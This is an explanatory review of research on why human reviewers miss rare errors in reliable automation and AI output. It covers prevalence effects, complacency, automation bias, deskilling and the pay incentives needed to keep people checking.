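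The last row penalizes mistakes but gives no credit for right decisions. Treating a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm almost exactly cancels the rarity of the errors, and the best detection rate returns to about 84%. Out of 1,000 items, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but also flag about 158 correct items, so only one flag in twenty would be right. If the system improved until 0.1% of its output was wrong, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the same policy.

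So it is rational to miss some rare errors, and a low detection rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Missing them becomes a fault if the reviewer's incentives differ from the organization's. For instance, a developer bears the whole burden of stopping to investigate a harmless command, while the employer and its customers suffer most of the harm from a lost database. It is also a fault if the reviewer misjudges the stakes, perhaps by treating a destructive command as no worse than an ordinary bug. Misjudging how often errors occur would have a similar effect, since the formula also includes *p*.

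### How closely people follow the formula

Applying the formulas for d′ and *c* to Fleck and Mitroff's averages for participants who could not correct their answers gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels, while *c* rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then to 1.4 as tools became rarer. With equal payoffs, the formula for the best criterion gives *c* values of 0, 0.6 and 1.0. These participants were more reluctant to report a tool than they needed to be, even when tools were common, but their criterion shifted slightly less than the best criterion did. The estimates are rough because participants made only about six false alarms in total at the lowest prevalence.

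The same method can estimate how much worse the radiologists seemed to consider a miss than a false alarm. In the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers, their hits and false positives match the best policy for someone who thinks a miss is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, the figure was less than 2. Perhaps the radiologists weighed misses far more heavily when they thought the patients were real. They may also have adjusted only partly to the difference in prevalence, in which case neither figure describes how they actually weighed the two errors. Either way, they still missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, even though they reported cancer there much more readily than would be justified if the two errors were equally bad.

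People may not choose their criterion deliberately. Before every 200 trials, Fleck and Mitroff told participants how common targets would be and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically, but misses rose anyway. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn the bias implicitly, from experience. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, extra rewards for rare targets helped participants detect them, but prevalence had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. A reviewer who knows that a particular error would be catastrophic may therefore still use a criterion suited to ordinary errors.

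The formula also takes sensitivity as given, so it cannot justify shortcuts that reduce it. A reviewer who reads only the first line of a command has less evidence, which lowers d′. This may still be a sensible way to save time if errors are rare and do little harm, but rarity reduces detection more when sensitivity is low. At an error rate of 10% with equal payoffs, the optimal detection rate is 46% for a d′ of 2 and less than 5% for a d′ of 1.

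### From pictures to text, code and approvals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. Caruso and colleagues sorted the material in their studies into medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and the letter tasks meant finding a T among Ls, not reading. None of the experiments described here tested whether people miss a larger share of errors in prose or code, or approve a larger share of bad decisions, when those errors or decisions are rarer.

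The argument for a stricter criterion should also apply to reviewers of text and code, because the formula works for any uncertain judgment with two possible answers. It is less clear that these reviewers quit early in the same way. A screener can look over a whole bag in a few seconds and usually knows what a knife looks like. A code reviewer may have to work out what a function does before seeing that it is wrong, and can read every line without noticing the error.

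The closest evidence comes from tasks in which people judge one case at a time, where the effect often depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Song and Wolfe found the same for spotting road hazards, and Lyu and colleagues found it in both experts and novices identifying cancerous blood cells. Across the visual-search experiments in the meta-analysis, the criterion also shifted more when people got feedback after every trial.

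Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one by one into categories, then made one category rarer. People began to include more borderline items in that category, apparently because they came to doubt their idea of what belonged there. A reviewer who did this would start flagging harmless output as the system improved.

Code reviewers rarely learn immediately whether they should have accepted a change, since a bug may not surface for months. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much rarity affects these reviewers. Developers who approve an agent's commands, however, usually see each command run without obvious harm a moment later. This resembles the laboratory condition with the strongest effect, in which people are repeatedly told that their "no" answers were correct, although a command can also do damage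 that nobody sees.

Someone watching an agent work doesn't see a series of separate trials. In its experiments, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found no effect of target frequency on false alarms. One proposed reason is that people who don't have to answer for each case have fewer occasions to guess based on how common targets have been. A stricter criterion may therefore explain the errors approvers miss better than those watchers miss.

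Anthropic's test cannot show whether people reviewing permission prompts miss dangerous commands more often when those commands are rare, because no group in the test saw them often. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same number of prompts, including the same few dangerous commands. The remaining prompts would contain many other dangerous commands for one group and few for the other. Comparing how often each group refused the shared commands would measure the effect of rarity.

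## How experience with a reliable system weakens checking

People who have used a reliable system for some time tend to check it less. Aviation safety specialists called this complacency before anyone had measured it well. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), NASA's incident-reporting program had a code for complacency, which its 1976 manual defined as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Much of the later argument is about the word "unjustified", because it is often sensible to check a good system less.

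Complacency comes from what a person has learned about a particular system, so it need not affect how the same person checks a system they distrust.

### The flight-simulation experiments

The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). It reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The 1992 report appears to describe the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

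Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a fault moved the pointer on one gauge away from its normal position. If the system detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the system missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the computer reset the fault.

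The experimenters varied how many of the 16 malfunctions the automation caught.

| Group | Caught by the automation in each ten-minute block | Left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

The groups with constant and variable reliability did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the variable group caught significantly more of the failures. It caught over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group averaged about a third over the experiment. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, which left all 16 malfunctions in each block to the participants. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

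Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and hold that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone whose automation changes every ten minutes has more reason to reconsider their view of it.

The experiment compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Averaged over the session, both were equally reliable, at about 72%. Within the constant condition, Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between people whose automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions and people whose automation caught 56.25%. With only 24 participants in the whole experiment, they could easily have missed a difference. People often cite the experiment as proof that higher reliability makes people check less, but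 it did not quite show that.

Other experiments did find that the level of reliability itself affected checking. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but they still did worse than people who monitored without automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots, using three types of reliability and either 30 or 60 minutes of training, and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

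When a system becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer, so people may miss more of them because of the prevalence effect rather than because they trust the system more. Rarity cannot explain the gap between the constant and variable groups in the 1993 design, because both groups had to catch the same number of failures on average.

In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Detection was "very efficient" and did not depend on whether reliability was constant or variable. This counts against the idea that trust alone makes people careless, since the automation was as trustworthy as before. People seem to check less when they have something else to attend to. A developer who answers email while a coding agent runs is like a participant in the first experiment. A developer who only watches the agent is closer to a participant in the second, though the vigilance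 decrement becomes a problem for that developer after half an hour.

### Reliability closer to that of real systems

A cockpit system that missed one malfunction in eight would never enter service. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that real automation might be between 99% and 100% reliable and suspected that complacency could matter at that level too. Few experiments have tested systems close to that reliable. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested four levels of alarm reliability in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, with a maximum of 93.75%.

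If automation fails once in a thousand cases, an experimenter needs very long sessions to observe even a few failures per person. Experimenters therefore usually include one failure and count how many participants notice it, which gives a single yes-or-no result for each person. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in 1996 and found that when people had other tasks to do, fewer noticed the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

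In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, which also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and was worst on the most mentally demanding displays. In his earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which appears to describe the same two studies, Bailey (2004) calls complexity one of the most important influences on performance.

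Trust rose with reliability in both studies, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. This fits the usual explanation of complacency, but it doesn't establish that trust was the cause. Participants using more reliable automation also had fewer failures to find, because this design, unlike that of the 1993 experiment, does not keep the number of failures equal. Either trust or the rarity of failures could have produced the decline in monitoring.

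The first failure after a long faultless run is the hardest to catch because the person has no experience of the system failing. Later failures are usually easier to catch, since people start looking for them after the first. The 1993 results suggest that this adjustment can be slow, because the constant group still lagged behind during the 20 minutes without automation.

### Complacency and bias as products of attention

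Automation complacency and automation bias began as separate subjects. Complacency research was mostly about people supervising a process, as in the flight simulation. Automation bias research was about people making decisions with an aid. It distinguished errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid did not alert them, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice from the aid.

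A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick shows how large omission errors can be. Students performed a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups had the information on their gauges, so having a mostly accurate aid made people worse at noticing it.

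Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, a person's character, the workload and the properties of the automation determine how much attention the person gives to the raw information. When giving it less attention has no bad consequences, the person learns that this is safe and gives it even less. A failure with visible consequences can reverse the process, but such failures are rare in a reliable system.

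Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. It occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated one, as in the 1993 study. Automation bias also affected experts, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1997 that moving the automated gauges to the center of the screen, where participants were already looking, did not remove the monitoring problem. People can apparently look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. A record that a reviewer opened a file or scrolled to the end is therefore not proof that they processed its contents.

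The model is better at organizing existing findings than at predicting new ones. It includes so many influences that almost any pattern of errors would fit it. Its most specific and useful claim is that the effect comes from competition for attention. The single-task experiment directly supports this claim, because the effect disappeared there.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that most experiments on complacency did not measure it. An operator with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not show that the operator was complacent. An operator is complacent only if they look less often than the best possible strategy requires. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their objection that calling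 behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The definition used by Singh and colleagues, "inability to detect an automation malfunction", is open to the same objection.

A simple calculation shows what the best strategy might look like. Suppose that each failure stays visible for *D* seconds and that an operator looks at the display every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least as long as *D*. The chance that a look falls within any given failure is *D*/*T*. If the automation leaves *r* failures per second to the operator, catching one is worth *V*, and each look costs *k* in attention taken from other work, the operator's average gain per second is

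(*rVD* − *k*)/*T*.

If *rVD* is greater than *k*, looking more often helps until *T* equals *D*, when the operator catches every failure. If *rVD* is less than *k*, every look is a net loss, and the operator should not look at all. Making the automation more reliable lowers *r*, but the best amount of checking stays the same until *rVD* falls below *k*, when it drops to zero.

In the flight simulation, faults lasted ten seconds, so catching all of them would take 60 looks in each ten-minute block.

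| Reliability of the automation | Failures left to the operator per block | Looks needed per failure caught |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 7 | about 9 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 30 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 375 |
| 99.9% | 0.016 | 3,750 |

At 99.9% reliability, checking is worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than the effort of 3,750 looks. Someone supervising a nuclear reactor should probably keep checking, but not someone supervising a spell-checker. The calculation assumes that every look takes the same effort and that a person who looks always notices the fault. In practice, a few glances between other tasks take very little effort, so the best amount of checking would fall more gradually as reliability rises.

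*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a more detailed model of this kind to earlier data from a multi-task flight simulation. It also concludes that the best strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. People whose automation was constant and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the best strategy would allow. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what complacency predicts. This suggests that they began with a poor strategy and slowly improved it.

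The experimenters had also told the 1993 participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, which gave them some reason to neglect the gauges. But the variable group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on those tasks, so the constant group was probably checking too little. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a slight drop in performance on those tasks.

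In a 2008 study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. They worked out which readings someone would need to verify each diagnosis and recorded how many of those readings each participant opened. Participants generally checked less than they needed to. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, although some people who checked too little still avoided the error.

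Measuring what people look at can support a claim that they are complacent, but only if there is a standard for how much looking is worthwhile. That standard depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. Fully verifying every diagnosis is the right standard only if a wrong diagnosis would be serious enough to justify the time.

### People who accept wrong advice from AI

Recent experiments with AI have mostly tested the narrower question of whether people accept wrong advice. Since people can do that on the first case they review, these experiments are better evidence for automation bias than for complacency.

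In 2025, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods published one of the larger studies. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge whether the patients in ten historical cases were heading for an emergency. Participants worked either without AI or with an AI's prediction, an explanation of what had influenced it, or both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did more than 50% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did roughly 100% worse, and the explanations did not prevent this.

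The experiment varied the prediction's accuracy from case to case. It did not give one group a more reliable AI than another, so it cannot show whether months with an accurate system would make nurses more likely to follow a bad prediction. It does show that an average can hide serious errors. An AI that usually helps a little and occasionally misleads people badly could look useful in a trial with few difficult cases.

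*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on Greek teachers that isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from AI. All the teachers saw the same piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. The experimenters randomly labeled the score as coming from a person or from AI, and separately made it too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far each teacher's corrected mark remained from a fair one. They had preregistered the experiment, which limits how freely they could choose their analysis afterwards.

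Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 working teachers took part and describes one of the exercises. Four of its five parts were ticked as correct, which made the work worth eight points, but the score shown was five. Teachers could find the mistake just by adding up the points on the screen. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, when a score was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after the teachers' review was 22% larger if the score was labelled as AI.

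The two groups given harsh scores differed only in the label, so the experiment is good evidence that believing a score came from AI changed how teachers corrected it. The 22% is a relative difference in the size of the remaining error, not in the number of teachers who accepted the score. Because it is relative, teachers must also have left some error in the scores labelled as human. An account by Dolan (2026) is headlined *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to predict how well they will check it.

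The experiment did not vary the AI's reliability or give teachers time to get used to it, so whatever made them defer to it was already present when they started. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says that people tend to assume human oversight works without testing it, and that future projects will examine whether cheap interventions could change how teachers use AI tools.

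Nicolas Spatola's experiments come closer to testing complacency because participants had time to start relying on the system before it went wrong. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that gave each person direct answers, instructions for working out the answer, or both. People who got direct answers relied on the chatbot more. In a second experiment, the chatbot later began to give wrong guidance on new problems, and earlier reliance on direct answers made people perform worse on them.

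This suggests that reliance learned from correct answers can carry over to incorrect ones, even when the person could have solved the problem alone. But Spatola varied the form of the help, not how often it was right. No one has yet given several groups the same AI at different levels of accuracy for weeks, then shown all of them the same errors. For now, the evidence that higher reliability weakens checking comes mainly from simulated cockpits and control rooms.

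### How much of the work the system does

A system can also become harder to supervise because it takes over more of the task, even if it makes no fewer errors. Researchers call the amount of the task a system takes over its degree of automation. A system with a low degree might gather information or highlight part of it. One with a higher degree recommends what to do, and one with the highest degree carries out the action itself.

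In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. At higher degrees, people and automation together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had been using a higher degree of it performed worse. Their situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what was happening and what would happen next, also tended to be worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

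The losses were most serious when automation moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. People can accept a proposed action without working out what is going on, which they would have to do to choose one themselves. A coding agent that asks for permission to run a command has already chosen the action, and the developer only has to approve it.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how general the pattern is. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used simplified tasks, often with students. In a 2020 study, Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators working with different degrees of automation in a realistic control-room simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect.

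A study that finds no routine benefit from more automation is a weak test of whether that benefit brings losses elsewhere. But trained crews have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge about their plant, all of which students in a laboratory lack. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect the pattern among people who supervise alone with little training, but much less reason to assume that an experienced crew will suffer losses of the same size.

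### Losing the skill to recognize an error

Long use of automation may also leave reviewers unable to recognize an error even when they pay attention to it. Bainbridge made this argument about operators who have to take over by hand, and it applies equally to people who only judge whether the machine's output is right.

Loss of skill differs from complacency because looking harder does not make up for it. If a complacent reviewer were warned that a particular item contained an error and took the warning seriously, they would look harder and find it. A reviewer who had lost the skill would still miss the error at full attention because their sensitivity, in the terms of signal detection theory, would be lower.

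Short periods of automation do not seem to be enough to cause it. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people completed four cycles of ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual control. Their performance showed no lasting decline when they returned to manual work. This result is weak evidence about the effects of months of automation.

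The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

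| | Examinations without AI | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the AI tool arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result did not come from beginners who had never learned to work without help.

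A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the decline, because other things changed during the same months. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier or more tired doctors might explain part of the decline. Patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. Three months is also a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had spent years acquiring.

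Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was about 25%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI before the tool arrived. Randomized trials generally find that such tools raise detection, so the doctors' own skill could have fallen by more than the tool added. But a change in patients or workload that lowered every rate would produce the same figures.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the tool to mark something, and so searched the screen less actively when it was off, rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Such a habit could develop in three months much more easily than a loss of knowledge. Testing the doctors on recorded images that they knew contained adenomas would help to separate the two explanations, because doctors who had only changed their habits should still recognize the growths when they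 looked for them.

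## Why it is costly to motivate people to look for rare errors

A reviewer who could recognize an error may still decide that looking for one is not worth the effort. Suppose that checking an item carefully costs the reviewer *c* (here a cost, not the criterion) and raises their chance of catching an error by *D*. If the reviewer earns a reward *R* for each error they catch, and a share *p* of items are wrong, careful checking brings in an extra *pDR* per item on average. It pays only if

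*pDR* ≥ *c*, which means *R* ≥ *c*/(*pD*).

The reward therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*. If *c* is $0.50, which is a minute's work at $30 an hour, and *D* is 0.6, the reviewer needs about $8 per caught error when 10% of items are wrong, $83 at 1% and $833 at 0.1%.

In the earlier calculation about how often to look at a gauge, the operator received the full value of every failure caught. An employee gets only what the employer chooses to pay. Suppose a missed error costs the company $10,000 and the employee nothing. At an error rate of 0.1%, careful checking saves the company an average of $6 per item for $0.50 of effort, so the company wants it done, but the employee has no financial reason to do it.

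### What the employer pays for

The cost to the employer depends on what triggers the reward. A reviewer might get a bonus for each error they catch, or get a payment for every item and forfeit it if they miss an error. The table assumes that a reviewer who doesn't check catches no errors, and that the employer offers the smallest reward that makes careful checking worthwhile.

| Error rate *p* | Reward needed | Expected pay per item with a bonus per catch | Expected pay per item with a forfeited payment |
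|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.33 | $0.50 | $8.00 |
| 1% | $83.33 | $0.50 | $83.00 |
| 0.1% | $833.33 | $0.50 | $833.00 |

As errors become rarer, the bonus for catching one gets larger but the reviewer earns it less often, so expected pay stays level. If the reviewer instead receives a payment for each item and forfeits it for missing an error, a reviewer who accepts everything unread loses only 1 payment in 1,000 when the error rate is 0.1%. The payment has to be large enough for that one loss to matter, and the employer pays it on almost every item. Each caught error therefore costs the employer about $1.4 million, compared with $833 under the bonus.

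Paying a bonus for each error caught creates other problems. The employer must confirm that each flagged item is wrong, and a reviewer who loses nothing by flagging a correct item may flag everything. The reviewer's income also becomes erratic. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer who spends a minute on each item catches about one error every 28 hours and has about a 24% chance of earning no bonus in a 40-hour week. Most people would want extra pay for taking that risk.

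Fines would also keep expected pay constant. An employer could pay $0.83 per item and fine the reviewer $833 for each missed error, which would leave a careful reviewer with $0.50 per item on average. But one miss would cost the reviewer the pay for 1,000 items, and few employees would accept that.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described how it becomes more expensive to keep people checking AI as it becomes more accurate. They called this the "human-AI contracting paradox." In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one.

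In the model that Yin and colleagues use, a worker receives an AI's answer, knows the probability *p* that it is wrong, and chooses how hard to check it. The employer cannot see this effort. More effort makes the worker likelier to correct an error, but each extra bit is more burdensome and helps less. Pay cannot be negative and depends only on whether the final answers are correct. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer and the worker is indifferent to risk, then expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* falls to sustain any given level of effort.

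The forfeited payment fits these assumptions because it is equivalent to a fixed sum for each correct final answer, and its cost grows in the same way. The bonus per catch does not fit them, because the employer must know that the AI's original answer was wrong and that the reviewer corrected it. Fines do not fit them either, because they make pay negative. Bastani and Cachon's paradox therefore arises from rewarding final accuracy, which does not distinguish a reviewer who corrected an error from one who received a correct answer and did nothing.

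Effort declines more smoothly in the model of Yin and colleagues than in the simple calculation, where the reviewer either checks or doesn't. In one version, the chance of correcting an error equals the effort *e*, and effort costs *e*²/2. If the error rate is *p*, a worker who receives *R* for each correct answer does best to choose *e* = *pR*. If *R* stays the same while the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, effort falls by 90%.

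Yin and colleagues also prove that pay must grow without limit as errors become rarer, even under more elaborate rules based on final accuracy. For a worker indifferent to risk, it must rise at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), which triples as *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%. The proof assumes a fixed number of tasks, however, and an employer who can add tasks as errors become rarer can keep the expected cost per item roughly level. In the simple calculation, the employer could offer one prize of about $2,300 if no errors slip through in 1,500 items. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would win it 55% of the time and a careless one 22% of the time, which is just enough of a difference to make checking worthwhile. The expected cost is about $0.84 per item. But a reviewer who worked carefully for 25 hours would still have a 45% chance of getting nothing, and the employer would have to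 discover every error that slipped through.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors and reward people for catching them, so that the incentive depends on the number planted rather than on how many errors the AI makes.

According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, companies that face the paradox may delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which would lower the reward needed to motivate checking. If 1% of all items are wrong but all the errors fall within a recognizable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. By the simple calculation, a reward of $8 is then enough to make checking worthwhile there, compared with $83 if the errors could be anywhere.

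These results apply to people who weigh pay against effort exactly as the models assume. Yin and colleagues test their method on survey and protein data but assume how workers respond to pay, so their experiments cannot show whether real reviewers behave this way.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a related prediction with professional recruiters. In his model, people check an AI's recommendation only if they are unsure enough about it, and checking always reveals the right answer. Suppose the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right decision. A reviewer would check every recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and would make no mistakes. The same reviewer would accept every recommendation from an AI that was right 95% of the time, and would be wrong in 5% of cases. The reviewer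 would still be better off with the more accurate AI, because the effort saved would outweigh the value lost to mistakes.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

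He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and he told them which accuracy to expect. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without feedback. The table gives his estimates for those 32 applications, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics and excluding 19 people who failed an attention check. The accuracy score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

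| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% | 7.1 |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% | 7.4 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% | 7.2 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a clearly significant difference. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, which was the other measure of effort. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions (*p*-value 0.52), and the difference in the accuracy score was borderline significant (*p*-value 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI mainly to experienced recruiters, but the estimates for experienced and inexperienced recruiters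 are too imprecise to establish that.

In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly but not significantly better decisions than recruiters without AI, and they did not spend significantly less time. The clearest effect is that people took longer with a visibly weaker AI, which does not quite show that a good AI made them less attentive. Some retellings go further than these results. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none.

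Recruiters with the 85% AI would have made about 11 percentage points more correct decisions if they had followed every recommendation, because they overrode it too often or in the wrong cases. The experiment gives some evidence that people work harder when they expect more errors, but it also shows that their extra judgment can make the result worse. Even the better AI was wrong 15% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand items.

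### Accountability for checking

Many reviewers are salaried and get no bonus for catching an error, so their reason to check may be that someone could ask them to explain a mistake. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, studied this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, one by stating that the shop was open around the clock. The experimenters told one group to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the other that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

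Participants who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the two false posts, but no more likely to accept the two accurate ones. Le and Kunz found a similar pattern among 160 retail workers who judged an AI summary of customer reviews. The summary included a claim that customers liked the color options, which no review had mentioned.

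In another experiment, participants had to check a refund request in which the AI had failed to mention a missing charger. Low accountability clearly increased complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants also had other urgent work. This fits the flight-simulation result that people monitor less well when they also have to attend to other tasks.

In a summary for the service-research group SERVSIG, Le and Kunz say that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency, ahead of overconfidence in AI. Their evidence does not quite establish this. The main analyses appear to use how accountable participants said they felt, not which group they were assigned to, so the results may partly reflect conscientious people both feeling more accountable and checking more. The instructions also told the two groups to do different amounts of checking, and some participants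 may just have followed them. When Le and Kunz compared complacency with overreliance on AI as explanations for accepting false output, the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiments also leave out the main difficulty, which is that errors are rare. Half of the marketing posts were wrong, and in several other experiments participants saw only one output, which always contained an error. If reviewers are accountable only for errors that get through, their incentive to check weakens as errors become rarer, just as it does with a forfeited payment. A manager can ask how a reviewer checked any item, including a correct one, so this kind of accountability need not weaken. In Le and Kunz's experiment on a warranty claim, however, accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and accepting wrong output, compared with accountability for following the process.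 That advantage may not last when almost every result is good whether or not anyone checks.

### Care without payment per error

Legal liability can impose much larger losses than an employer could. Suppose a missed error would cost a professional $100,000 if someone traced it to them, and the chance of that is 1%. Each miss then has an expected cost of $1,000, which makes careful checking worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 0.08%. Le and Kunz mention two lawyers who were fined for submitting court citations that an AI had invented. The risk of a penalty did not deter these two, but we can't infer from their case how many other lawyers check their citations because of it.

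Dell'Acqua selected his recruiters partly on their record on the platform, so reputation probably mattered to them. Many said their main goal was to satisfy the client. The recruiters with the almost perfect AI had very little to gain by checking it, yet they spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI and opened about as many sections. A model based only on pay and effort would not predict this. But Dell'Acqua hired them for an hour at a fixed rate, so they may have given up little by checking, and an hour is too short to show whether such care lasts.

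The radiologists described earlier caught most of the cancers in their ordinary screening work, even though radiologists do not normally earn a bonus for each cancer they find. This gives some evidence about professional norms under more realistic conditions, but professional duty, liability and reputation could all have contributed, and the study did not separate them. The Wharton article claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements to support this.

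Distrust of AI can also keep people checking. In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate the AI make better decisions because they check more, but this result depends on his assumption that checking always gives the right answer. That assumption did not hold for his recruiters, who followed the almost perfect AI only about 85% of the time, even though he had told them it was right in more than 99% of cases. Nearly all of their departures from it were mistakes. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) suggests that such distrust can arise because an AI may fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and still outperform them at tasks they find hard.

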